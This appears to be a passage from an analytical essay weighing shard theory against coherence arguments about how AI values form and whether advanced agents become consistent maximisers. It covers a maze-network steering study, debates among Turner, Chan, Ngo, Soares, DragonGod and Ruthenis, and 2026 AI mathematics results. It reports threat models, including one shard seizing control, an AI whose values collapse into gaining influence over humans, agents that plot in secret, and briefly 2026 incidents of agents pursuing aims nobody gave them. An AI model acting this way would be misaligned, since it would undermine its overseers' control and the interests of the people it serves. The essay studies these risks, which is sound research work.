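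| | 9. The account describes how human values form. | Evidence about people |
| Structure of the trained agent | 1. Shards make up the agent, or at least model it well. | Choices in different contexts, and ideally a look inside |
| | 2. Shards generally care about concepts in the agent's world model. | A way to identify those concepts inside the agent |
| | 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped. | A way to observe planning |
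| Control later on | 5. Agentic shards seize power. | Agents that can plan around their own future situations |

A forced-choice test on a finished commercial model bears mainly on thesis 1, and only weakly, because a model's choices can change between contexts for many reasons. Testing the theses about formation requires control over training. Researchers can have that control with small networks and models whose weights are public, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and outsiders do not know which of its answers earned reward. Thesis 5 concerns goal-directed shards that steer the agent away from situations that would activate rival shards. Answers to isolated questions provide almost no evidence about that.

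Chan himself doubts several of the theses. On thesis 4, he thinks treating reward as the agent's goal is a decent first approximation. As developers train a system on more kinds of task, fewer features of the world correlate with reward in all of them, so training should increasingly favour agents that aim at reward itself over those that aim at an imperfect proxy.

Turner replied that a trait can be advantageous and still never develop, because there may be no route to it. Wolves with sniper rifles would do very well, but no series of mutations leads to a wolf with a rifle. Similarly, training can reinforce only what an agent has done. If a game-playing program could collect a million points through a glitch that takes 300 exact actions, it would practically never perform them by chance, so it would never learn to exploit the glitch. Turner still put 2 to 5 per cent on agents that decide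 mainly by something very close to reward, and about 60 per cent on agents that give reward at least some weight for its own sake. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what an agent will happen to try during training.

Chan's evidence on theses 6 and 7 comes from small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face. These networks solve the task with waves of particular frequencies. A one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) used three to five main frequencies, while a simpler kind of network of comparable size used up to 50. Even among transformers with the same data and settings, the number and choice of frequencies varied with the random starting point. So the architecture affected the result, and the training data alone was not enough to predict it. But two networks can do the same sums by different methods, and frequencies are very different from values.

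Pope argues that morality must be fairly easy to learn from varied experience, because blind and sighted people have much the same morality although their senses give them very different data. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to shape an AI's values, but it counts somewhat against a strong reading of thesis 6, under which different paths should lead to noticeably different values.

### What the account forbids

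Turner insists that "a shard did it" can't explain every behaviour. If it could, shard theory would be empty. In the well-known obedience experiments, people followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Shard theory attributes this to past rewards for deference, which came in situations where authorities were present. Bright blue paintings and small dogs don't produce such obedience, and it would count seriously against the theory if normal people turned out to be especially deferential around them. Pope gives a similar example on AXRP. People aren't anxious around tall sunflowers, and shard theory gives no reason to expect them to be, because no innate reward circuit has anything to do with tall sunflowers.

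For a language model, this means that context-dependence alone is not the prediction. The changes have to follow the history of reinforcement. Suppose a model chooses an outcome $x$ over $y$ with probability $p_0$ when someone puts the bare question to it. Let $p_R$ be the probability in a context where training rewarded choices like $x$, and $p_N$ the probability in an equally unusual context where training rewarded neither option. The shard account predicts that

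$$p_R - p_0 > p_N - p_0,$$

with the left side clearly positive. If the three probabilities are $p_0 = 0.5$, $p_R = 0.8$ and $p_N = 0.52$, the account has passed a test. If $p_R$ and $p_N$ are both 0.8, something other than the reward probably caused the change, such as the mere presence of a writing task.

Researchers should also run the comparison before reward training begins. If the model already gave 0.5, 0.8 and 0.52 then, text prediction produced the pattern and the rewards didn't add to it. The essay flip was reported without either comparison, and nobody outside Anthropic can say whether training rewarded Claude for choosing bigger themes in school essays.

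Several results would count against the account:

- Developers reward a choice in one kind of situation, and the model makes it no more often there.
- The reward changes choices by the same amount everywhere, including in situations that have nothing to do with the rewarded one.
- Contexts that played no part in reward training shift choices as much as contexts that did.

None of these results would refute shard theory outright, since reward might, for example, fail to reinforce a choice that the model never tried. But they would be surprising if shard theory were true, and fairly ordinary if a model's context-dependence came only from imitating text.

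Pope acknowledges that most of the account's successes so far are retrodictions, meaning that it fits things people already knew. He does count the contextuality of language models as a success, but it is a small one, because imitating many different writers would also make a model contextual.

Pope also predicts that future AI systems will not optimise for roughly the same thing in every context, or that any that do will be useless. He recalls a language model that its developers had trained too hard to produce positive text, and which steered conversations to a wedding party. When it couldn't, it ended the document and began a new one about a wedding party. Filan pointed out that such a model needs flexibility, since getting to a wedding from an arbitrary topic is a different problem each time. Filan's point seems right, and it limits what Pope's example can establish, because a model can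 pursue a fixed end by flexible means, and the coherence account requires only the fixed end.

### The missing definition

These tests all assume that one can tell which situations are similar to the rewarded ones. This was easy in the juice example because the toy model came with a list of two features, but nobody has such a list for a large network. If a model is rewarded for honesty in customer emails, a defender of shard theory can explain an increase in honesty in poems by saying that both are writing, or the lack of an increase by saying that the contexts are different.

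Chan's main complaint is related. He knew of no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in an agent from a description of it. The informal definitions also differ somewhat. Pope and Turner describe shards both as contextually activated influences on decisions and as sets of computations that past reward strengthened. Elsewhere, Pope describes them as the dense regions of a continuous distribution over the possible agents inside a network. When Filan asked Pope whether the same shard both proposes plans and judges them, he declined to answer because he saw no evidence for preferring one picture to another.

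Shard theory's vagueness matters when comparing it with coherence-based accounts. One critic pointed out that the theory, as stated, doesn't exclude shards that are small agents with their own utility functions, each active in certain contexts. Another reader observed that if "shard" is only a name for certain computations in a trained network, no predictions follow from the word alone. Turner has conceded that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake.

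Still, a vague concept can guide research until a better one replaces it. Chan suggested looking for shards in small reinforcement-learning agents, and Turner and his collaborators did this in 2023.

### The maze study

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Each network received an image of the maze and moved one step at a time, and reaching the cheese ended the round with a reward of 10. During training, the cheese always lay in the top-right corner, within an area that ranged from a single square to 15 by 15 squares depending on the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. That network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on 100,000 mazes.

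The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. Sometimes the network went to the cheese, and sometimes it went towards the top-right corner instead. From a larger sample, they kept 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the two places diverged at some square, so that the network had to choose. Always guessing that it would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the square where the routes diverged to the cheese, and the number of steps between that square and the cheese.

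That is a moderate improvement, and it does not by itself show that the network has two goals. An agent with a single utility function could value both places and prefer whichever was near enough, but its choice would depend on how many steps away the cheese was. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even among mazes with the same number of steps, as though seeing cheese nearby activated the pursuit of it regardless of the walls. This is closer to what the shard account predicts.

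Mini and colleagues also examined 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid over the maze, and they found by eye that 11 of them tracked the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with numbers from another maze. The network's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

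Next they set a single number out of 32,768, in one of the cheese channels, to +5.5. The network often walked to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit did not work everywhere, and it was more effective for places near the network's usual route to the corner. The researchers measured this by averaging the probabilities of each move along the path to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave 0.647 and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also have tracked cheese in ways they had not found.

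In a further experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's internal activity differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference while the network was running made it pursue the cheese much less. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it head there more often. To the researchers' surprise, the two edits did not interfere with each other when combined. But adding the cheese difference did not make the network pursue cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not keep it away from the corner.

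This is decent evidence for thesis 1. The network pursues two things, both of which were associated with reward in training, and researchers could strengthen or weaken its pursuit of one with little effect on the other. The result also supports the modest form of thesis 4, since a corner without cheese brings no reward. But separate parts do not rule out a single utility function, which can be a sum of separate terms. The network also only reacts to an image of a maze, and nothing in the study suggests that it could notice a conflict between its goals.

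One critic offered to bet that Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would find the cheese in more than 69 per cent of new mazes after the same training, and perhaps in all of them. If he is right, the learnt goals depend on the learning algorithm as well as on the rewards and their order, and proponents of shard theory would have to say which algorithms it covers.

### From the maze to reasoning models

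Turner later said he had stopped writing about the theory because he burnt out before getting past introductory material, and because theoretical progress had come to seem less important while he had not confirmed even some basic suspicions, such as that real systems develop several situational shards. He regarded the maze study as evidence for that suspicion, but the study concerns structure in one kind of small network and provides little evidence for or against most of the claims about language models.

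The shard account has become more relevant to language models since then. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became a major new stage of training in 2025, according to a review of the year by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025). Developers give a model problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and the model develops strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. Reward shapes these strategies much more than it shaped the essay style of a 2023 chatbot.

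Shard theory's predictions are less clear. In a forum discussion of whether the theory still holds up, one contributor judged that it describes the decisions of current language models fairly well but does not rule out later systems that become maximisers or learn to pursue reward. A system clever enough to have the concept of reward could come to aim at it directly. Turner's reply about the glitch is also weaker for a model that reasons in writing, because such a model may be able to work out a trick it would never have found by accident.

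Chan's argument about varied tasks also applies here. A thousand programming and mathematics problems may have little in common except that a program checks the answer. If training strengthens whatever helps the model pass that check, the resulting influence will be active in nearly every situation the model trained on. Under shard theory, this influence would still be a shard, but one with a very wide context, and it might be hard to distinguish from a single stable goal with a forced-choice test.

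## How context-bound values could become consistent

An agent whose shards are much narrower could also become consistent later, if it noticed that its values conflicted and changed how it makes decisions. Turner expects many shard-based minds to end up consistent.

### Dogs and diamonds

In a forum exchange about what happens to shard-based agents in the long run, Turner imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Some situations lead it to look for dogs and take care of them, and others lead it to seek diamonds. Sometimes these values interfere with each other, as when the agent daydreams about dogs when it should be working, and so it gets less of what it cares about.

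To illustrate the loss, suppose the agent has ten hours a day. An hour with dogs gives one unit of dog care, an hour of concentrated work gives one diamond, and an hour of daydreaming gives neither. The agent spends four hours with dogs and six at work, but daydreams for two of the six, so it ends the day with four units of dog care and four diamonds. If it spent five hours with dogs and five working without daydreaming, it would have five of each.

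The agent can see that this is better without deciding how many diamonds a dog is worth, because the change is better for both dogs and diamonds. The daydreaming routine is therefore a dominated strategy by the agent's own values, and the agent loses something every day it follows the routine, even if no dealer ever exploits it.

The two values don't agree on everything, though. If the agent stops daydreaming and spends $d$ hours with dogs, it gets $d$ units of dog care and $10 - d$ diamonds. Any $d$ between 4 and 6 is better on both counts than the old routine, but the concern for dogs favours the upper end of that range and the concern for diamonds the lower end. Suppose the agent settles the matter by adopting a weighted sum as its utility function:

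$$U = w\,d + (1 - w)(10 - d).$$

With $w = 0.6$, each hour moved from work to dogs adds 0.2, so the agent spends all ten hours with dogs and gets no diamonds. It is now perfectly consistent, and as far as diamonds go it is much worse off than when it daydreamed. A function with diminishing returns behaves better:

$$U = w \ln d + (1 - w)\ln(10 - d).$$

This is highest at $d = 10w$, so any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 improves on the old routine in both respects.

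Turner attaches a condition to his conclusion that serves the same purpose as the limits on $w$. The agent chooses its utility function using the values it had before the change, so it will reject one whose foreseeable results look absurd by those values. His example is a universe tiled half with the barest things that count as dogs and half with the barest things that count as diamonds. He thinks an agent makes a utility function to guide its own decisions and has no reason to adopt one that defeats that purpose. He therefore considers it a fairly mild claim that a wide range of shard-based minds would end up as expected-utility maximisers.

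He also expects the agent to become consistent first in the situations it is likely to meet, since working out a policy for very strange ones would waste computation. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay by the forum writer DragonGod, quotes Turner as saying that the yardstick doesn't immediately give him one utility function for all contexts. His position is therefore weaker than the claim that one goal governs everything an AI does, but it still fits the coherence account, which requires only approximate maximisation.

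### Objections to Turner's condition

Turner's questioner wondered why the agent would stop at a rule of thumb. An explicit utility function that fully represented both values would prevent conflicts even in situations the agent had not foreseen. It would also help the agent merge with similar agents, which would remove conflicts between them too.

The questioner was more worried about Turner's condition. Shards need not be clever or rational, so they might pick a bad function. In the example, a weighted sum with $w = 0.5$ gives every split of the day the same score of 5. The agent could adopt it, keep spending five hours on each, and see nothing wrong. If diamonds later became slightly easier to find, it would abandon dogs altogether. The condition would not prevent this, because it rules out only the bad results that the agent foresees.

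The function might also suit the AI but not us. Even an AI that acquires roughly human values could weight them differently, and a compromise that satisfies all of them might leave out things that people care about. Competition could force AIs to become more like optimisers before they are ready, or to build other AIs that are more competitive but riskier. The questioner compared this to the difficulty humans have in stopping their own AI race.

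I think these are good reasons to doubt that the result would be safe, but none is a reason to doubt that the agent would become consistent. If anything, competition makes consistency more likely.

### How one shard could gain control

One shard might also displace the others without any compromise, as Chan's fifth thesis describes. Most shards may be little more than reflexes, but an agentic shard has a specific goal and pursues it strategically in every context. For example, a concern for health could lead someone to avoid the street with the sweet shop, so that their craving for sweets never becomes active. The craving then leads to no reward, so nothing reinforces it, while the concern for health stays useful and gets stronger. Developers often add regularisation, a training pressure that shrinks or removes parts of a network that contribute little, and this would make an unused shard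 decline faster.

Suppose, as a toy model, that each round of training weakens every shard by 10 per cent and then adds 1 to the strength of any shard that led to a reward in that round. A shard that earns a reward every round settles at a strength of 10, where the gain balances the loss. If the concern for health and the craving both start at 10 and the person then stays away from sweets, the craving falls to about 3.5 after ten rounds and 1.2 after twenty, while the concern for health stays at 10 because it still earns a reward every round.

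Avoiding situations that activate a rival shard can weaken it only if the agent can influence which situations it trains in. When developers choose every prompt, a model cannot avoid these situations. It has more influence during long tasks, where its early steps determine what it sees later. Once training has stopped, avoidance can keep a rival shard inactive but cannot weaken it.

A group of shards can also gain control. One critic pointed out that a few strongly correlated shards may have enough influence to decide nearly everything, so a mix of shards doesn't imply mixed behaviour. For example, if shards with 40 per cent of the influence always favour the same action and the rest mostly cancel each other out, the 40 per cent will usually prevail. The agent could then behave much as if it had a single utility function, although most of its values had no part in choosing what it did.

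### Replacing several values with a simpler one

In *ricraz's shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, Richard Ngo complains that advocates of shard theory are so keen to refute the idea of a rational maximiser that they ignore how rational agents might emerge from shards. *Value systematization* (2023) gives his own answer, which is that agents can systematise their values by coming to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Utilitarians, for instance, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may then conclude that it matters only when it is useful, and start lying when it isn't. In shard terms, a coalition has formed that leaves honesty with almost no power.

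Ngo thinks something similar could happen in AI systems. An AI that values emotional connections with people and also values appearing trustworthy might systematise these into the goal of gaining influence over humans. Training could encourage this because neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and because a model's reasoning about conflicts between its goals might end up in its weights. Conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values, works against this. Training usually changes a network only a little at a time, and developers may want to prevent sudden shifts because such shifts make a model unreliable.

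It is hard to estimate the strength of this process from people, who often systematise their moral views but rarely their tastes in food. Ngo suspects that AI systems may systematise their values less than humans do, because they have more capacity and data than a brain and so less need for simple values. He acknowledges that the whole idea is speculative.

A commenter objected that an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake has no reason to replace them with some W that summarises them. It can use W as a shortcut for planning while still caring about X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the economy because that helps them both, but it would still be doing so for their sake. The commenter attributes the cases where people do make the swap to drift, in which they reason about W so often that they forget what it was for.

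Ngo replied that values are often too vague to keep as they are. Until someone has a broader theory, it may be unclear what counts as lying, or which rule to follow when two conflict. I find this convincing for values like honesty, but less so for a value that was precise from the start. The commenter's example was wanting a particular gear to turn once a minute, and understanding the machine better gives no reason to change that.

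*Value Formation* also describes a path from many influences to one. In its example, training turns a toy agent from a bundle of heuristics into a superintelligent optimiser.

Even if an agent becomes consistent, its later values may be hard to predict from its earlier ones. Nate Soares criticised Turner's proposal for training an AI to care about diamonds partly on these grounds, in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He observes that most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but someone can drop a nuclear bomb. A person who reflects on this might decide to care about distant people as much as they now care about those in front of them, or to care about those in front of them as little as they now care about distant people. The stronger feeling doesn't necessarily win either, since someone who enjoys mocking their opponents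 but has a faint sense that it's wrong might decide to stop.

Turner answered that an AI still mainly motivated by diamonds will want to stay that way, so it will reject plans that it knows would change this. That seems right for an agent with one dominant value. But Soares expects only some of the AI's shards to concern diamonds, and many others to concern things like understanding the world. Turner didn't say in that answer what would happen to such an agent.

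### Whether contextual values merge at all

DragonGod denies that reflection leads to a single utility function. The essay criticises what DragonGod calls strong coherence, which means choosing whatever action maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. Humans and other animals don't behave like this. Evolution selected them for reproductive success, yet they value friendship and play for their own sake. DragonGod asks those who expect strong coherence to explain why neither animals nor large AI models have it, and to point to systems that become more coherent with longer training. DragonGod describes the essay as low-confidence speculation.

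The main argument, from DragonGod in a related discussion, is that shards have no fixed weights. Caring about dogs might count for much more in the park than in the office. If the weights depend on context, adding up the shards doesn't give one function over outcomes. DragonGod thinks no amount of reflection would change this, because the values are contextual by nature.

This is correct about the agent as it is, but shifting weights can leave the agent worse off. Suppose that in the park a unit of dog care has a weight of 0.7 and a diamond 0.3, and that in the office these weights are reversed. The agent starts with five of each. In the park, it accepts an offer of one unit of dog care for two diamonds, because it gains 0.7 and loses 0.6. In the office, it accepts one diamond for two units of dog care, again gaining 0.7 and losing 0.6. It now has four of each, as it did when it daydreamed.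 Under either set of weights, it would have done better to refuse both trades.

An agent that noticed this could use a single exchange rate for anything it can trade across contexts and leave its other habits alone, so the weights argument doesn't rule out merging. But the agent might care whether it gets its dog care in the park or the office, as Grace's creature might care whether it buys a red ball on a Tuesday. In that case it has lost nothing, because it got each thing where it valued that thing most. DragonGod would then be right that the agent has no reason to adopt a single utility function defined only over dogs and diamonds, although a function that also took the place into account could describe it.

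Another commenter thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent would reorganise its muddled contextual influences into something more like a utility function, to get more of what it wants. On this view, humans are a poor counterexample because they cannot rewrite themselves. The commenter did not expect any agent to become fully coherent, but saw no reason for a superintelligence to remain as incoherent as a human.

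DragonGod replied that this assumes the conclusion, and that they would never take a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximiser, because it would destroy most of what they value. Refusing the pill is sensible if somebody else has written the utility function, but Turner's agent writes its own and can reject any that leaves out too much. DragonGod also said they would take pills to edit particular desires that interfere with values they endorse more on reflection. The person they were arguing with pointed out that this would make them more coherent. Many such edits could make an agent much more consistent, even if it never wanted consistency for its own sake.

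A 2023 survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein gives some support to DragonGod's view. Experts tended to rate more intelligent entities as less coherent, with a single ant the most coherent and a human the least. But a creature that does very little can easily look coherent, and the ranking could change with the measure used. Sohl-Dickstein suggests measuring coherence in machine-learning systems by their robustness to changes in the environment, where humans would do well, and in animals by the share of their resources that goes to survival, where humans would do badly.

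nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, opposes fixed goals for another reason. Caring about something means caring about an item on one's map of the world, and since the map can change, values have to be open to revision as beliefs are. This is a good argument against a goal that can never change. It is a weaker one against consistency, since an agent can revise its values from time to time and still avoid wasting dogs and diamonds in between. DragonGod, too, allows that avoiding dominated strategies influences how people act on their values. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether a utility function must be permanent, which the coherence account doesn't require.

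### Four combinations

Shard-style accounts describe how values form, and coherence-based accounts describe what advanced agents become, so both, either or neither could be true. Turner and Soares disagree sharply about whether shard-based AI would be safe, but both seem to expect context-bound values to give way to something like maximisation. Omohundro and Yudkowsky expect advanced agents to become more consistent, and their arguments don't depend on how the values formed.

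It is harder to find anyone who holds that values are never context-bound. Chan comes closest when he argues that varied training favours agents that aim at reward itself, although he sympathises with much of the shard account. Nobody in this debate holds that agents have general values from the start but remain inconsistent, though Bales's example of a company board with cyclic votes shows that this is possible.

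| | Advanced agents become consistent | Advanced agents remain inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Values form context-bound | Turner, with his condition; Ngo; Soares; *Value Formation* | DragonGod |
| Values do not form context-bound | Chan, in part | No defender; Bales's board as an illustration |

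## Whether present models belong to the class that coherence arguments describe

The dispute over whether agents become consistent is mostly about advanced agents, but the available experiments are on language models. Thane Ruthenis's December 2023 essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that these are different kinds of system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly every mental task people can.

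### Ruthenis's argument

He wrote that the classical worries about AI come from looking at people. People steer the world towards their goals, and cleverer people are better at it. They can plot and deceive. Reflecting on their values sometimes leads them to conclusions far from their instincts, and groups whose values differ only slightly have fought each other viciously. A system with more of these abilities and different values would be dangerous. The worries are therefore about systems that model the world and act on it much as humans do.

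Ruthenis thought the coherence arguments and the more hopeful findings could both be right, because they are about different things that share the name "AI". The coherence arguments are about AGI, while the hopeful findings are about whatever present training methods produce. Nobody would study the computer-controlled enemies in a shooting game from 2000 to learn how a language model works. Applying findings about language models to AGI assumes that the two classes overlap, and he saw little evidence that they do.

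He said in the comments that shard theory applies to general intelligences, both humans and AGI, but is an incomplete account of them. He seems to think it leaves out their ability to override values learnt in particular contexts by reasoning about consequences. A language model could then be a fair example of how context-bound values form, but of little use for predicting what happens to them once an agent reflects.

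Ruthenis also drew a conclusion from the good behaviour of language models. The disagreement involves three claims that can't all be true:

- Language models are general agents, or will become general agents with scale.
- General agents can plot in secret to get what they want.
- Language models can't do this, however large they are.

Ruthenis and his opponents all accepted the last claim, but he rejected the first and they rejected the second. In his view, a model's good behaviour shows only that the model isn't general.

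Three claims can't all be true: that language models are capable, reflective agents, that such agents approximately maximise one utility function, and that no such function comes close to fitting the models' choices. Which one to doubt depends on how confident you were in each beforehand. Someone who is certain of the second claim, the coherence account, will always conclude that the models aren't capable, reflective agents, and then no finding about language models could count against the account. To avoid this, we need evidence about whether the models are such agents that is independent of their inconsistency.

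### The replies

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought "nearly no data" was overstated. He would have accepted the narrower claim that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about more powerful systems. But he thought researchers could get significant data from careful experiments on present models, for example by deliberately building a model with a particular flaw and studying it.

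He also asked where in the system planning happens. A language model runs through its network once for each token, and a single run may be too short for much planning. A system that writes out its reasoning, reads it back and acts on it could still plan well. Greenblatt gave a probability of about 15 per cent to AI that can automate research and development but can't do any non-trivial planning within a single run. If planning happens mostly in the written reasoning, a forced-choice test that allows only a one-letter answer examines just part of the system, and the system as a whole could be more consistent than that part.

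Ruthenis conceded that he might have been too keen on a striking title, and that present models provide some data on how optimisation pressure and reinforcement schedules work. This helps the shard account more than the coherence account, because the shard account is largely about what reinforcement does.

Turner objected to the comparison with humans because people also tend to care about each other and not to destroy the world, so picking different facts about them can lead to a very different forecast. He argued that an analogy supports a conclusion only if the two systems share the causal mechanism that produces the outcome. An analogue computer can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both. Shard theory proposes a shared mechanism for people and AI, namely learning from prediction and reward in a network that starts out roughly random. Turner asked what mechanism would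 lead future AI to have goals that connect across contexts, so that it reliably pursues them over time.

He did expect dangerous agents eventually, but he thought their agency would come from structures that developers build around a model, not from hidden plotting within a single run. He put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5 to 15 per cent if things continued on their course at the time.

Ruthenis replied that the two sides had about equally good evidence. Each relied on a comparison that might not hold (with humans or with language models) and on an ambitious theory that nobody had made rigorous. This probably described the 2023 debate fairly, but it doesn't answer Turner's question.

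Turner's standard also helps in judging evidence about inconsistency. Future systems will probably learn from reward, as present ones do, so a finding about how reward changed a model's choices could apply to them too. The coherence account relies instead on systems repairing their inconsistencies. A forced-choice test run in separate conversations leaves out this repair, so inconsistent answers in such a test are weak evidence about a system that can make these repairs.

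Another commenter considered the usefulness of language models modest evidence that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-directedness. It could have turned out that a system had to be as goal-directed as a chimpanzee to be as useful as a language model. Animals pursue their own ends, and you usually have to offer them a treat to get work out of them, whereas language models summarise novels and write code without being offered anything. The commenter put the likelihood ratio at 1.5 or 2, which would raise a 50 per cent credence to 60 or 67 per cent.

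Ruthenis answered with a story in which a tribe adopts a puppy from a nearby technological civilisation. The puppy grows up loyal, but the tribe can't infer from this whether the civilisation plans to seize its land. The commenter replied that the tribe already knows how human motivation works, whereas nobody knows how future AI will be motivated, so even a distantly related system provides some information. They also asked when someone who wasn't yet updating on evidence from language models would start. This question is difficult for Ruthenis. If the updates should grow as systems become more like AGI, as the commenter proposed, then the models of 2026 should be stronger evidence than those of 2023.

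A later reviewer also thought the essay overstated its case, but agreed that the theories that predict catastrophe from future AI also predict roughly the present level of good behaviour, because present systems don't yet make decisions in the conditions those theories are about. If so, present good behaviour is almost no evidence for or against these theories.

### The forecast and the mathematics of 2026

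Ruthenis tied his exemption for language models to a forecast that developers could make them a thousand times larger without the models gaining agency. He thought this lack of agency would also keep them from doing anything very interesting, such as making great discoveries by inventing whole fields on their own. In his view, lifting this limit on their abilities would also leave no limit on how dangerous they could be.

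The results since then that most challenge this forecast are in mathematics. For a February 2026 challenge called First Proof, mathematicians chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. AI models solved over half of them in a week, with varying levels of autonomy, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). That spring, the amateur mathematician Liam Price gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of one of Paul Erdős's problems, and the model produced a solution, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

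The biggest claim came on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, meaning a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, and OpenAI credits the proof to an internal AI system. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked together for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages. That averages 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent.

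The status of the proof was less clear. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. Soon after the announcement, International Business Times cautioned that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. This makes an error in the reasoning much less likely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

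Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that mathematicians had been trading rumours about where the proof came from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. If the agents had relied on unpublished human work, the proof would be weaker evidence of what they can do alone.

If the proof stands, models have done something very interesting, and that part of the forecast was wrong. But they haven't invented a field. *AI Is Transforming Mathematics. Will It Conquer the Field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) found in May that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts the year's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The counterexamples would include an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem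 in geometry, which the company announced in May. A smooth flow that breaks down is also a counterexample. One writer on AI timelines has suggested that a more demanding sign of originality would be mathematicians taking new concepts from a model's reasoning and using them in further theory.

### What counts as a language model

Ruthenis allowed for an exception. When a commenter on his 2023 essay suggested that programmers could build a planning agent out of language models and ordinary code, he replied that such a complex setup would not meaningfully count as "just an LLM". Ten thousand agents exchanging millions of messages may well be such a setup. A model with extensive reinforcement training may be another exception, since the essay doesn't make clear which kinds of fine-tuning count.

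This reply defends the forecast, which would be in doubt if OpenAI's system were just a language model. But if the system is something more, it falls outside the argument that language models aren't the kind of agent the classical worries concern. The commenter also pointed out that if developers build general reasoning out of language models, findings about language models will be relevant to it.

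In 2025, Ruthenis defended his position differently, arguing in *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* that language models could automate formal mathematics without being general. They can consider far more information at once than a person can and recall obscure theorems from every field, so they can solve problems for which a human would need a new idea. A computer can also check a proof, so a model that gets stuck can try again. Ruthenis gave about 80 per cent to scenarios in which language models never become general and at most improve themselves up to some disappointing limit. He gave 10 per cent to their suddenly becoming general and 5 per cent to their being general already, but warned that he wouldn't stand by the exact numbers.

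He compared language models to sleepwalkers. They fail at simple trick questions that resemble familiar ones, and often repeat the mistake when asked to reflect on their answer. In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, his 2025 predictions about AI progress, he expected reinforcement learning to produce only "fixed-horizon" agency. Models would manage slightly longer tasks at steeply growing cost, but would never learn to stay on course in tasks of arbitrary length in any field. In September 2025, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he wrote that he was more certain than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, though he still saw about a 20 per cent chance that they would transform or end the world.

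All of this predates the mathematical results of 2026 and fits them fairly well. The Navier–Stokes system used an enormous amount of computation on a problem whose answer a computer could check. Ruthenis deserves some credit for predicting that such results wouldn't require generality.

But this defence makes Ruthenis's position harder to test. In 2023, anyone could have checked whether language models were still outside the class by looking at what they achieved. If a model can settle a famous open problem and still not be general, such achievements no longer help decide the matter. The remaining test is whether models can innovate, and Ruthenis says he can't define innovation precisely.

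The forecast about agency has proved less accurate than the one about discoveries. A system that works towards a proof for 88 hours has agency in a practical sense, even though OpenAI chose the problem and had first assigned easier ones to smaller groups of agents. In 2026, developers also disclosed incidents in which agents pursued aims that nobody had given them. Neither the work on the proof nor these incidents establishes that a model has its own goals that last from one task to the next.

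### Capability, persistence and reflection

Whether a system belongs to the class that coherence arguments describe involves at least three questions: how capable it is, whether it pursues goals persistently, and whether it can reflect on its own values. Much of the debate treats these as a single question, although the answers can differ for the same system.

| System | Capability | Persistent pursuit of a goal | Reflection on its own values |
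|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine | Superhuman, but only at chess | Within a game | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering separate forced-choice questions | Broad | The test doesn't require any | Little opportunity |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | Very high in mathematics, if the proof stands | For 88 hours, on a problem OpenAI chose | Unknown |
| An adult human | Broad | Often for years | Yes, but with limited power to change |

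Capability is only one of the conditions that the coherence account depends on, and a chess engine can become much stronger without meeting the others outside chess. If capability alone were enough for coherence arguments to describe a system, the inconsistency of present models would count substantially against the account, and each new proof a model produced would strengthen that evidence.

A language model that can do research mathematics can probably recognise a cycle in its own preferences, provided that it has access to its earlier choices. In 2023, a defender of the coherence-based account could still say that models reasoned too poorly to do this. If a more capable model remains inconsistent, the explanation more likely lies in what it cares about or what it can change.

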